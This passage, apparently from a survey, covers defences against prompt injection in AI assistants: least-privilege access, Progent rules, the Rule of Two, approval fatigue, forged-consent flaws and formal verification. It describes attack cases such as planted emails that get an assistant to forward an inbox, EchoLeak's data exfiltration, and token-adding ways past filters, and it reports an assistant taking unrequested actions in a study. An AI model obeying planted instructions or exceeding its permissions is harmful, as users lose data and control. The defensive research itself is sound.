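A hijacked assistant can do only what its accounts, tools and computer allow. Developers and users can therefore limit the damage by giving the assistant only the access its work requires, even if they don't detect the attack. Security engineers call this the principle of least privilege.

### Limiting what the assistant can reach

An assistant that only summarizes mail needs permission to read messages, not to send or delete them. Many mail providers issue read-only tokens, which are strings of characters that a program presents instead of a password. The provider will then refuse the assistant's requests to send email, even if an attacker has fooled the model. If the token also allows sending, the assistant decides whether to send an email. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential may let a program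 into a system, but doesn't establish which actions the user has authorized there.

Tokens that expire quickly limit the damage from theft. TechRadar's *Here are the OpenClaw security risks you should know about* describes malware that stole a user's entire OpenClaw configuration file. Such a file contains keys and tokens for every connected service, so a thief can run the assistant as its owner until those credentials expire or the owner cancels them. Quick expiry does little against prompt injection, because the hijacked assistant has a valid token when it acts.

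A sandbox is an isolated environment in which a program can use only certain files and network connections. TechRadar recommends running OpenClaw on a separate machine or in an isolated container. This protects the owner's other files, but not the accounts the owner connects to the assistant, so a sandboxed assistant with full mail access can still forward every email in the inbox. Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability.

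Developers can also list the websites an assistant may contact. OpenAI's coding agent Codex has such a setting, and companies can restrict Anthropic's browser extension to approved sites. Data can still leak through an approved site, as EchoLeak showed when researchers sent data out through an approved Microsoft service. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) suggests a stricter rule for a travel assistant, which could open only addresses returned by trusted sources and never ones it had put together itself, so it couldn't hide a stolen password in an address.

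A list of approved recipients works similarly for email. It stops the assistant from sending the inbox to a stranger, but a hijacked assistant could still send a phishing link to everyone on the list.

### Progent

Fixed lists are hard to write for an assistant whose work changes with every request. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, use rules that can change during a task. Each rule allows or forbids calls to one tool, depending on the call's arguments, which are details such as an email's recipient. A simplified rule for an email tool looks like this:

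```
allow send_email when { to == "alice@example.com" }
```

A Progent rule can let the assistant email Alice and nobody else, because Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. When a call is blocked, the model gets an error message and can continue with the user's task. The rule doesn't limit what the email to Alice contains.

A language model writes the first set of rules from the user's request, before it reads any outside content. It can propose changes as the assistant learns more. Suppose the user asks the assistant to do what Alice's email "TODOs for the week" says:

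1. The first rules allow only a search for that email.
2. Alice's email asks for a summary of recent mail in the user's Slack. The model proposes rules for reading mail and posting to Slack.
3. The assistant looks up the user's Slack name. The model narrows the Slack rule so that messages can go only to that name.
4. One of the recent emails contains an order to forward the inbox to a stranger. If this fools the model that writes the rules, it proposes allowing the email.

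Ordinary software called an SMT solver, which checks logical formulas, then compares each proposal with the current rules. If A(P) is the set of tool calls that rules P allow, new rules P′ take effect automatically only when:

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

In other words, the new rules can't allow anything the old ones blocked. The change in step 3 passes this test, but the changes in steps 2 and 4 fail it and need approval, so an attacker can't widen the assistant's permissions unnoticed. However, whoever approves the changes has to tell the legitimate one from the malicious one.

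Without a defence, attacks on an assistant using GPT-4o succeeded 39.9% of the time on AgentDojo and 70.3% on ASB, another set of simulated tasks. Progent cut these rates to 1.0% and 3.9%, and the assistant completed about as many tasks as before. Shi and colleagues automatically approved every proposed change in these tests to imitate a careless user. The low rates therefore show that the model usually wrote good rules, but they provide little evidence about the approval step.

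Only 2.5% of AgentDojo attacks succeeded even when the researchers never changed the initial rules. None succeeded when a person reviewed the rules, but the researchers assumed that this person knew enough to reject a malicious address. Only 6% of proposed changes needed approval, so a real user would see few requests.

Three attacks aimed at the rule updates, two using fixed phrases and one using an automated search, raised the success rate only slightly. As the refund dispute showed, Progent can't stop an attack that uses a call the task needs. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that Progent's guarantees depend on correct rules and don't cover misleading answers.

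### The Rule of Two and Lockdown Mode

Meta's Rule of Two, its broader version of the lethal trifecta, restricts whole kinds of access instead of individual calls. Meta applies the rule to an imaginary mail assistant, Email-Bot, which has to give up one of the three properties:

| What Email-Bot gives up | How it works | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted input | It reads mail only from trusted senders | Help with everyone else's mail |
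| Private data and sensitive systems | It runs in a test environment | Any help with real mail |
| Changing things or communicating externally | It emails only trusted recipients, or asks the user to check each draft | Automatic replies to strangers |

The first option is still vulnerable if an attacker takes over a trusted sender's account. An assistant can also switch which property it gives up partway through a task. For example, it could search the web first and then lose its ability to communicate before it opens private files. Meta says the rule doesn't prevent false answers, and that a design that follows it can still fail if the user confirms a warning without reading it.

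OpenAI's Lockdown Mode is a ready-made restriction of this kind, aimed mainly at stopping data from leaking. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it for organizations in February, and OpenAI began offering it to personal accounts in June. The mode limits or turns off live web access, images in answers, file downloads, live connections to other services, Deep Research and Agent Mode, in which ChatGPT carries out tasks on websites. ChatGPT can still read stored copies of web pages, but it sends no request to the site, so no data reaches an attacker's server log.

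In Lockdown Mode, the user loses current prices and news, and most of what makes ChatGPT a personal assistant. Company administrators can keep selected apps, and selected actions within them, but data may leak through each one. A stored page can still contain planted instructions, so an attacker can still influence an answer. OpenAI recommends Lockdown Mode for people such as executives and security teams, and says most users don't need it.

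### Too many requests for approval

Other assistants keep their access and ask the user before they act. This works only if the user reads the request, and the best product data suggests that people often don't. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so the 97% alone doesn't show carelessness.

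Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the software replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode's filter blocked 89% of the same commands.

The testers worked in a test environment, so they may have been less careful than they would be with their own files. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to show that auto mode does better. But low stakes alone don't easily explain the drop during the session, because the stakes were low from the start.

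A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 reports of agents damaging files, found that failures of user review contributed to the damage in 105 of them. In 80 of those 105, the user had set the agent to approve its own actions.

People outside the software industry also approve things they didn't ask for. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 of them supervise an assistant through a simulated day of mail, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond the user's request, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who had to decide on every action approved these seven 40.3% of the time.

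Another group first wrote their own rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules and then approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Overall, they blocked about 40% of unrequested actions, compared with 60% in the group that decided on every action. Participants who chose "never" didn't see those requests, which may explain part of the higher approval rate. The unrequested actions came from the assistant itself, and some were fairly harmless, so the study doesn't show how many people would approve a theft.

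Asking for approval less often would help if the assistant asked about the right things. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Microsoft told a consultation by the US standards agency NIST that only high-impact or uncertain actions should go to a person. Anthropic and Perplexity both named approval fatigue as a core weakness. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that an assistant shouldn't treat a long run of approvals as permission to stop asking, because the approvals may reflect the user's tiredness rather than their preferences.

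### Requests that hide the relevant detail

A careful user can still approve a harmful action if the approval request leaves out what makes it harmful. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants to send an auditor only summary totals. A planted instruction gets the assistant to copy the raw invoices into a file called report.csv. The assistant then asks to send report.csv to the auditor, and both the file name and the recipient look right.

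The researchers tested four kinds of request on 80 volunteers, who made 960 decisions. Half of the proposed actions broke the user's instructions.

| What the request shows | Harmful actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact tool call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The call, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
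| The same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

In the invoice case, the last version states that the assistant built the attachment from raw invoice rows. This version's advantage over the log could be due to chance, since the plausible range runs from about 20 percentage points fewer harmful approvals to 4 more. Even with this version, people approved almost a quarter of the harmful actions. Each person made only 12 decisions, and half of the requests were harmful, so someone who sees one harmful request in thousands would probably do worse.

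The user's attitude may add to the problem, because people treat an assistant as a subordinate with a job to finish and are less suspicious of it than of a strange email. *Are You Sure?* (2026) describes this as a shift from asking "Is this safe?" to asking "Is this done?"

### Forged consent

In some products, the agent writes the description that the user approves. *What You Approve Is What Executes* (Weng, 2026) explains that a hijacked agent can therefore describe a harmless action and run a different one. To prevent this, the harness should write the description from the actual tool call, then run exactly that call. If any detail of the call changes after the user approves it, the harness should ask again.

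An attacker may also be able to fake the user's action. In July 2026, Manifold Security showed that another browser extension could start tasks in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension. Claude for Chrome watched Anthropic's website for a click on a certain button, then started the task named in the button. It didn't check whether a person or a program had made the click. Any other extension that could run code on the site could therefore create the button and trigger the click itself, which Manifold did with six lines of code.

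The attacker could choose only from nine fixed tasks, a limit Anthropic had added after an earlier flaw. Three of these tasks read the user's Gmail, calendar or latest Google document. By default, the user still had to approve the task before Claude read anything, and Manifold rated the flaw's severity at 7.7 out of 10. With the setting "Act without asking", the task ran silently, and Manifold rated the severity at 9.6. Training the model wouldn't fix the flaw, because the request looked like the user's own.

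The Hacker News (2026) examined the extension's code and confirmed the flaw in version 1.0.80, seven weeks after Manifold reported it. Anthropic had released no fix by July 14. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, the company has since made the extension generally available. By default, it now lets a classifier approve actions that seem safe and match the user's request, though users can switch back to manual approval. If the forged click still works, the classifier might accept the task as the user's request.

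### Ordinary software flaws

The forged click was a mistake in the harness, and an assistant can have many such mistakes. In January 2026, the researcher Mav Levin disclosed a flaw in OpenClaw, CVE-2026-25253, with a severity of 8.8 out of 10. If the owner opened a malicious link, an attacker's website could steal the token that controlled the assistant and then run any program on the owner's computer, without having to manipulate the model.

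OpenClaw's developers fixed this in version 2026.1.29. Before the fix, the internet-scanning company Censys had found more than 21,000 OpenClaw installations that anyone could reach over the internet, TechRadar reports. Many used unencrypted connections. Outsiders can try any flaw they find on a reachable installation, though they won't necessarily get in. Owners can prevent this exposure by keeping OpenClaw's control port off the public internet and connecting through a private network.

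A company's mistake can also expose many assistants at once. Moltbook, a separate service built on OpenClaw, left its database open four days after launch and exposed the access keys of 1.5 million agents.

### Official advice and who bears the loss

On May 1, 2026, six cybersecurity agencies from the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand published joint guidance on AI agents (CISA, 2026). The guidance advises organizations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access to sensitive data or critical systems, and to use them only for low-risk tasks, according to PAI Platform's *Five Eyes Agencies Issue Joint Guidance on Careful Adoption of Agentic AI* (2026). Giving an assistant full access to its owner's mail would go against this advice.

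The agencies also advise organizations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to prioritize reversibility and containment over efficiency, as quoted in AutoKaam's *Five Eyes Guts Agentic Rollouts, Bleeds the Productivity Pitch*. For example, an assistant that moves messages to the trash is safer than one that deletes them permanently.

The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre, some of whose advice is for individuals, recommends read-only access where possible, approval before an assistant sends external email, deletes data or spends money, and limits on tool calls and spending. It also recommends logging what the assistant read and did. The Dutch data protection authority advises organizations not to run experimental agents such as OpenClaw on systems that hold sensitive data.

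Who has to pay when an attack succeeds is often unclear. The joint guidance lists accountability as one of five main areas of risk, according to TechInformed. Existing payment law only partly settles the question. In the US, Regulation E limits a consumer's losses from unauthorized electronic transfers, but generally not if the consumer gave the person who made the transfer the means of access. Regulators wrote that exception with people in mind, so a user who gave an assistant their bank login and then lost money to a planted email might have to argue about whether the exception applies.

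## Formal verification of assistants

In formal verification, a developer states mathematically what property the software should have, which is called the specification, and proves that the software has it. The proof can cover every attack of a stated kind, including attacks nobody has invented yet, while a test shows only how an assistant handled the attacks somebody tried. A program called a proof assistant, such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle, can check every step of the proof.

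A proof about an assistant usually covers only one part of it:

| Part | Example of a provable statement | What the proof leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A model used as a filter | If the filter blocks a text, adding up to 20 tokens at the end won't get it through | Texts with other wording |
| The harness | No tool call runs unless the policy allows it | Whether the policy is right |
| The policy | No rule allows a payment to a new payee | Whether the harness enforces the rules |
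| One planned run | This program can't send the inbox to anyone, whatever the emails contain | The program for the next request |

### Noninterference

The classic specification for a harness that tracks labels is noninterference. Let A(t, u) be the protected actions an assistant takes, such as sending email, when t is its trusted input and u is its untrusted input. Noninterference requires that, for every t, u and u′:

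A(t, u) = A(t, u′)

In words, changing only the untrusted input leaves the protected actions unchanged.

Suppose the user asks for a summary of the latest email. One version of the email says that lunch is at noon, and the other adds an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. The summaries may differ, because showing the user a summary isn't a protected action here. But noninterference requires the assistant to send the same emails in both cases, and it sends none after the harmless version. If it forwards the inbox after the other, this pair is enough to disprove noninterference, whereas a proof must cover every possible pair.

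Suppose the user asks the assistant to send their free times to anyone who requests a meeting. One email requests a meeting and the other is a newsletter. A useful assistant replies only to the first, so its protected actions differ and it fails the test, even though nobody has attacked it.

The confidentiality version of noninterference has the same problem. It requires that changing only the user's private data leaves everything an outsider sees unchanged. An assistant that sends out the user's free times violates this requirement by design, because those times depend on the user's private calendar.

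A useful assistant therefore needs exceptions, and the specification has to state them. For the meeting requests, an exception could let an email determine whether the assistant replies, provided the reply goes only to the sender and contains only free times. Endorsement means treating untrusted data as trusted, as FIDES can do with a yes-or-no answer. The fewer values the data can take, the less an attacker controls. If the data is one of eight fixed subject tags for an email, the attacker controls at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits.

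### Certified robustness of the model

Proofs about the model itself mostly concern small changes to its input. Randomized smoothing is one way to get such a proof for pictures. The software adds random noise to a picture many times, runs a classifier on each noisy copy, and returns the most common answer. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, no change to the picture shorter than R can alter that answer:

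R = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)]

- p₁ is a lower bound on the probability of the most common answer under noise.
- p₂ is an upper bound on the probability of any other answer.
- Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function.
- The length of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared changes to individual color values.

The software estimates p₁ and p₂ from samples, so the guarantee holds with a chosen level of confidence, such as 99.9%. With σ = 0.25, p₁ = 99% and p₂ = 1%, R is about 0.58 on a color scale from 0 to 1. An attacker who changes every color value by 16/255 in a picture of 224 by 224 pixels makes a change of length 24, which is about 42 times R, so the guarantee does not cover it. More noise gives a larger R but makes the picture harder to recognize, which is a serious problem for an assistant that must read small text on a screen.

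Erase-and-check gives a similar guarantee for text filters. To protect against up to d added tokens at the end, the software runs the filter on the full text, then on the text without its last token, without its last two, and so on up to d. It blocks the text if the filter blocks any of these versions. For every text P and every addition α of at most d tokens:

if the filter blocks P, erase-and-check blocks P + α

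Software can run a filter on a text and on each version made by removing 1 to d tokens from its end, then block the text if the filter flags any of them. If the filter flags a text P, the software is certain to block P with up to d tokens added to the end, because one of the shortened versions is P itself. This would stop an attacker from getting an instruction the filter recognizes past it by adding a short computed string. With d = 20, the check takes 21 runs of the filter. But if the attacker can scatter 20 tokens through a 500-token email, the software would have to check more than 10³⁵ versions. Each extra check also adds a chance of blocking a harmless text.

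Neither guarantee extends to arbitrary text of any length. Both start from an input that the model already handles correctly and cover only inputs close to it, whereas a stranger who writes a whole email can send text far from any such input. The EchoLeak email was a polite request that Microsoft's classifier accepted, and erasing tokens wouldn't have helped unless the classifier flagged one of the shortened versions as an attack.

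Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, argue that this limit is general. Their theorem is that if a system puts trusted and untrusted text in one stream and tells commands from data only by content, an attacker can always write text that the system has some nonzero chance of treating as a command. They only sketch the proof, and the chance could be as small as one in a trillion. But their underlying reason is sound, because wording alone can't show who wrote a sentence. The harness therefore has to record the source of each piece of text separately.

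### Defining a secure action

A proof about the harness needs a precise definition of an attack. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, base theirs on the situation in which an assistant acts. In simplified form, they call an action secure if:

T ∧ H ∧ (S ∨ H) ∧ D

- T: the user's task is allowed, and the steps so far serve it.
- H: this action serves the task.
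- S: every instruction that caused the action came from an authenticated source, such as the user.
- D: data goes only where the permissions allow.

An indirect prompt injection is an action for which both S and H are false. If the user asks the assistant to follow a recipe from an unauthenticated website, setting the oven to the recipe's temperature isn't an attack, because it serves the task. An email that gets the assistant to send out customer data while it is writing a summary is an attack.

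The formula doesn't fully match Siu and colleagues' own examples. In one, the user asks for groceries, and a recipe page specifies which of the user's payment cards the assistant should use. Siu and colleagues call this a violation because only the user may choose the card, even though paying serves the task. But a secure action must already satisfy H, which makes S ∨ H true, so S never affects the result and the formula permits the recipe page's choice of card. Under Zhang, Bertran and colleagues' definition, which is based on whether a source has authority over a decision, this would be an attack.

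To evaluate the formula, Siu and colleagues assume five "oracles", ideal functions that always give the right answer to questions such as which inputs caused an action. Nobody knows how to build these oracles for a language model, and real defences only approximate them. The paper contains no security theorem and no new experiment. Its list of properties comes from a review of 87 papers, and the researchers say they can't prove the list is complete.

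### A harness with proofs in Lean

Garby and colleagues proved noninterference for every program in the LLMbda calculus, a small programming language for assistants. Its programs can prompt a model, run code the model writes, and do part of the work in a copy of the conversation that the interpreter later discards. The interpreter labels every value and the conversation.

Models are partly random, so the definition compares probabilities instead of single runs. It also allows for runs that never finish, because the program loops forever or the interpreter stops it for breaking a rule. For two inputs that differ only in their untrusted parts, the theorem implies:

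½ · Σ |p(q) − p′(q)| ≤ (d + d′)/2

- p(q) and p′(q) are the probabilities of a result q with each input, ignoring anything labelled untrusted.
- d and d′ are the shares of runs that don't finish.

If every run finishes, the right side is zero, so the two sets of probabilities are identical. If 2% of runs fail to finish with one email and 6% with the other, the distance between the two sets is at most 4%.

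A second theorem guarantees that endorsement, which treats untrusted data as trusted, can't cause a leak of secrets. A third shows that the interpreter produces results with the probabilities the theory predicts, if the model's answers follow fixed probabilities for each conversation. Lean checked all three theorems, which apply to the program that calls the model, so users don't run a separate, unproved version.

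The theorems hold whatever the model writes, even if an attacker controls it completely. They require the developer to label each data source correctly and put a check in every sensitive tool. The tools must also be programs written in the same language, and real mail servers and banking systems are not.

Garby and colleagues built an agent called Randori in this language and ran it three times on each of AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks. With GPT-5.2 and no attack, Randori completed 75% of the tasks. CaMeL completed 37.5% with its policy checks on and 66.7% with them off. Because there are so few tasks, Randori's margin of error is about 19 percentage points.

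Garby and colleagues attribute CaMeL's low score to policies so strict that they make many tasks impossible. Randori's programs can endorse untrusted data, which lets it complete some of these tasks, such as acting on the contents of a file.

The agents also differ in how safely they retry. If CaMeL's program fails, the software sends the error back to the model, which tries again. This loop runs outside CaMeL's label tracking, and an attacker could use repeated failures to learn a secret one bit at a time. Randori debugs its program on artificial data first and accesses the real account only when the program works.

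Across three models, attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs. Both involved the same task, in which the user asked the agent to make a payment based on a text file whose contents the attacker had replaced. The agent had endorsed the file, so the theorems no longer protected the payment. Without endorsement, Randori blocked this attack, but with Qwen3.7-plus it also completed fewer tasks, 62.5% instead of 75%. Randori's planning model chooses what to endorse before it reads any untrusted data, so an attacker can't influence the choice, but the model can still choose badly.

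### Bounding the chance of a leak

Labels are simple when it is known whether a file is secret, but a harness may have to rely on a detector whose output is uncertain. In *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026) calculate an upper limit on the probability that a planned action breaks a policy. The harness blocks the action if this limit reaches a chosen threshold.

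In their main example, an agent redacts one file, combines the result with a second file, and sends everything to an outside company. The first file has a 90% chance of containing sensitive data, the second has a 20% chance, and the redaction tool fails 10% of the time. If these events are independent, the risk is:

0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09

0.09 + 0.2 − 0.09 × 0.2 = 0.272

But the tool may fail on the kind of data the first file contains, which would raise the first figure to 10%. If the two files also never leak in the same case, the probabilities add up to 30%. A harness with a threshold of 30% would allow the action under the first calculation and block it under the second.

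Finding the exact worst case takes a calculation that doubles in size with each new fact. The researchers therefore use a simpler one that tracks only single facts and pairs. Their theorem guarantees that its result is never below the exact worst case:

R_exact ≤ R_simplified

The harness may block too much but never allows an action whose worst-case risk, given the stated probabilities, is above the threshold. This guarantee depends on the assumption that an attacker can't make the detector or redaction tool fail more often than expected. A hijacked agent might be able to do that by rewording or encoding a file before it reaches the detector.

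The team tested the method on recorded agent runs, including 197 sequences of terminal commands, after leaving out cases too complex to solve exactly. They generated the detectors' error rates at random. The simplified method caught every terminal sequence whose exact risk exceeded the 50% threshold and blocked no others. A method that assumed independence caught 70% of them. The perfect catch rate follows from the theorem, so it is more informative that the simplified method blocked nothing unnecessarily and took 0.2 seconds on average.

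The method is harder to apply to long tasks. If an agent merges 50 files that each have a 2% chance of being sensitive, the worst-case chance that the result is sensitive is 50 × 2% = 100%, so the harness would block it at any threshold. The method also needs a rule for how each tool handles sensitive data. Solko-Breslin and colleagues consider such rules impossible to write in advance for scripts the agent writes as it works.

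### Verdicts on existing defences

Brijesh Dongol's *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, published in November 2026, avoids writing exceptions for each task. It compares an assistant with an imaginary reference assistant that follows the same plan under the same restrictions but never obeys untrusted text. A leak is a pair of possible secrets that an attacker can tell apart. The assistant is relatively secure if:

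leaks of the assistant ⊆ leaks of the reference

Suppose the user lets the assistant send their calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. An injection that makes it send the calendar leaks nothing new, because the attacker could have got the calendar with a genuine meeting request. If the injection also makes it send a password reset code, that is a new leak, because no email would make the reference send the code.

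When the assistant first reads untrusted text, a "fence" in the harness permanently withdraws every tool an injection could call. The main theorem is that every plan is then relatively secure, provided that the model's injected actions are single tool calls and the points at which it obeys an injection don't depend on the secrets. An assistant that has to send a reply after reading an email can't use such a fence for its email tool.

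The theorem rests on seven assumptions about the harness. A trusted interpreter must run the plan, and every call and every read must pass through the monitor that enforces the restrictions. Untrusted text may enter the context only after the monitor allows it. The attacker must not be able to see the assistant's internal steps or any effect of a refused call. A new session must clear everything the model retained from untrusted text, and outsiders must not be able to write to any trusted source.

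Dongol also proved or disproved relative security for 25 small examples of assistants, including these:

| Defence | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Marking untrusted text (spotlighting) | Leaks | Nothing forces the model to respect the marks |
| User approves a tool | Leaks | An injected call can use up the approval first |
| User approves an exact call | Secure, except through timing | An injection can send only what the user approved |
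| Limit of one message | Depends on the order | Secure only if the assistant uses it before reading untrusted text |
| CaMeL-style labels | Secure in the example with a fixed plan | The monitor also refuses the honest reply |
| The same labels, when the plan branches on an untrusted answer | Leaks | The attacker learns the secret from which branch runs |

These verdicts assume the worst possible model, so a disproof means that some model behavior would cause a leak. It does not mean that today's models are likely to behave that way, and spotlighting may still stop many attacks in practice.

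Relative security can also permit a disclosure most people would call a leak. Suppose the assistant lets outsiders guess a PIN and answers yes or no. The right guess can distinguish any two PINs, so an injection that gets the assistant to send the whole PIN adds no new leak under the definition. A stricter version of the definition rules this out, and the fence satisfies that version too. A monitor that blocks every call is also relatively secure, so the developer still has to measure how many tasks the assistant completes.

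The theory covers only assistants that fix their plan before reading anything untrusted, which excludes assistants such as OpenClaw, whose model chooses each tool call as it goes. It also covers only leaks, so it doesn't address a prompt injection that deletes a calendar without revealing anything.

### Cheaper proofs

Proofs about real software used to take too much work for most developers. According to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel, took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. CompCert, a compiler for the programming language C, took about three person-years.

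Language models are well suited to writing proofs because their mistakes do little harm. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that the proof checker rejects an invalid proof, so the model can try again. Models have quickly become better at writing proofs. In Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, written when Claude Code was new, an expert found that Claude Code could complete many difficult steps but still needed someone to manage the project.

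In October 2026, Anthropic and the verification company Theorem announced proofs for 123 open-source libraries. According to РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, Claude derived specifications from existing fuzz tests, which feed a program many varied inputs to see whether it crashes. It then proved that 239 entry points in the libraries can't crash under stated conditions. Rocq checked the proofs, which are about compiled machine code and so don't depend on the compiler being correct.

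The work also uncovered bugs that ordinary testing had missed. One bug in an image decoder appeared only with about 64 megabytes of input and more than 2 gigabytes of memory. Claude fixed bugs it found and proved the corrected versions safe. The guarantees cover only single-threaded programs for RISC-V processors in a simplified model of Linux.

Other evidence suggests that proofs find bugs that reading code doesn't. Category Labs' *finding bugs that frontier models miss* reports that verifying parts of the Monad blockchain revealed bugs that Claude Opus 4.8 had missed. Theorem's *lf-lean* claims a 350-fold speed-up over manual verification, but this was for translating material from Rocq to Lean. Starting from a complete Rocq version is easier than deciding what to prove about new code.

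A harness is a good candidate for formal verification because its security often depends on small pieces of ordinary code. A developer could prove that every tool call passes through the policy check, or that data keeps its labels when the assistant saves it to memory. A proof might also have caught the gap in Copilot's link filter that EchoLeak exploited, but only if the specification covered the less common link syntax.

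AI has helped prove theorems about assistants. Dongol produced about 31,600 lines of Isabelle with help from Claude Code, then checked that the formal definitions matched those in the paper. These proofs concern a mathematical description of a harness, so someone would still have to show that a real product matches it. Proving that a component never crashes also doesn't prevent its misuse, since an assistant could still use a verified mail library to send the inbox to a stranger.

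### What a correct proof can miss

A verified assistant can still do harm if its policy is wrong. A company might allow its assistant to email any internal address, forgetting that one internal mailing list includes outside contractors. A proof that the harness enforces this rule would be correct, but the contractors would still receive any mail the assistant sent to that list. Bhattarai and Vu prove that their checking system never runs an action its policy denies, but the theorem doesn't rule out actions the policy wrongly allows.

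The Gemini attacks started with invitations that outsiders placed on the user's own calendar. If a developer labels the calendar as trusted because it belongs to the user, every later step of a proof can be valid even though the assistant is following an outsider's instructions. Dongol warns that a calendar open to outside invitations isn't a trusted source.

**Tools may behave differently from their description.** A proof may treat showing the user an answer as a private step, but in EchoLeak, displaying the answer loaded an image, and the request for that image carried the stolen data. Dongol's theory also leaves out any tool whose reply depends on the assistant's request, such as a search engine run by an attacker, who would see the query before choosing the answer.

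**Harms outside the specification.** Siu and colleagues describe an agent that copies a sensitive file into a shared folder and later opens that folder to everyone. Each action can serve the user's task and pass the check, but together they expose the file. A single permitted action can also cause harm, like the email to Alice with a phishing link that ROPE allowed. Under a specification that covers only recipients and secrets, that email would count as secure.
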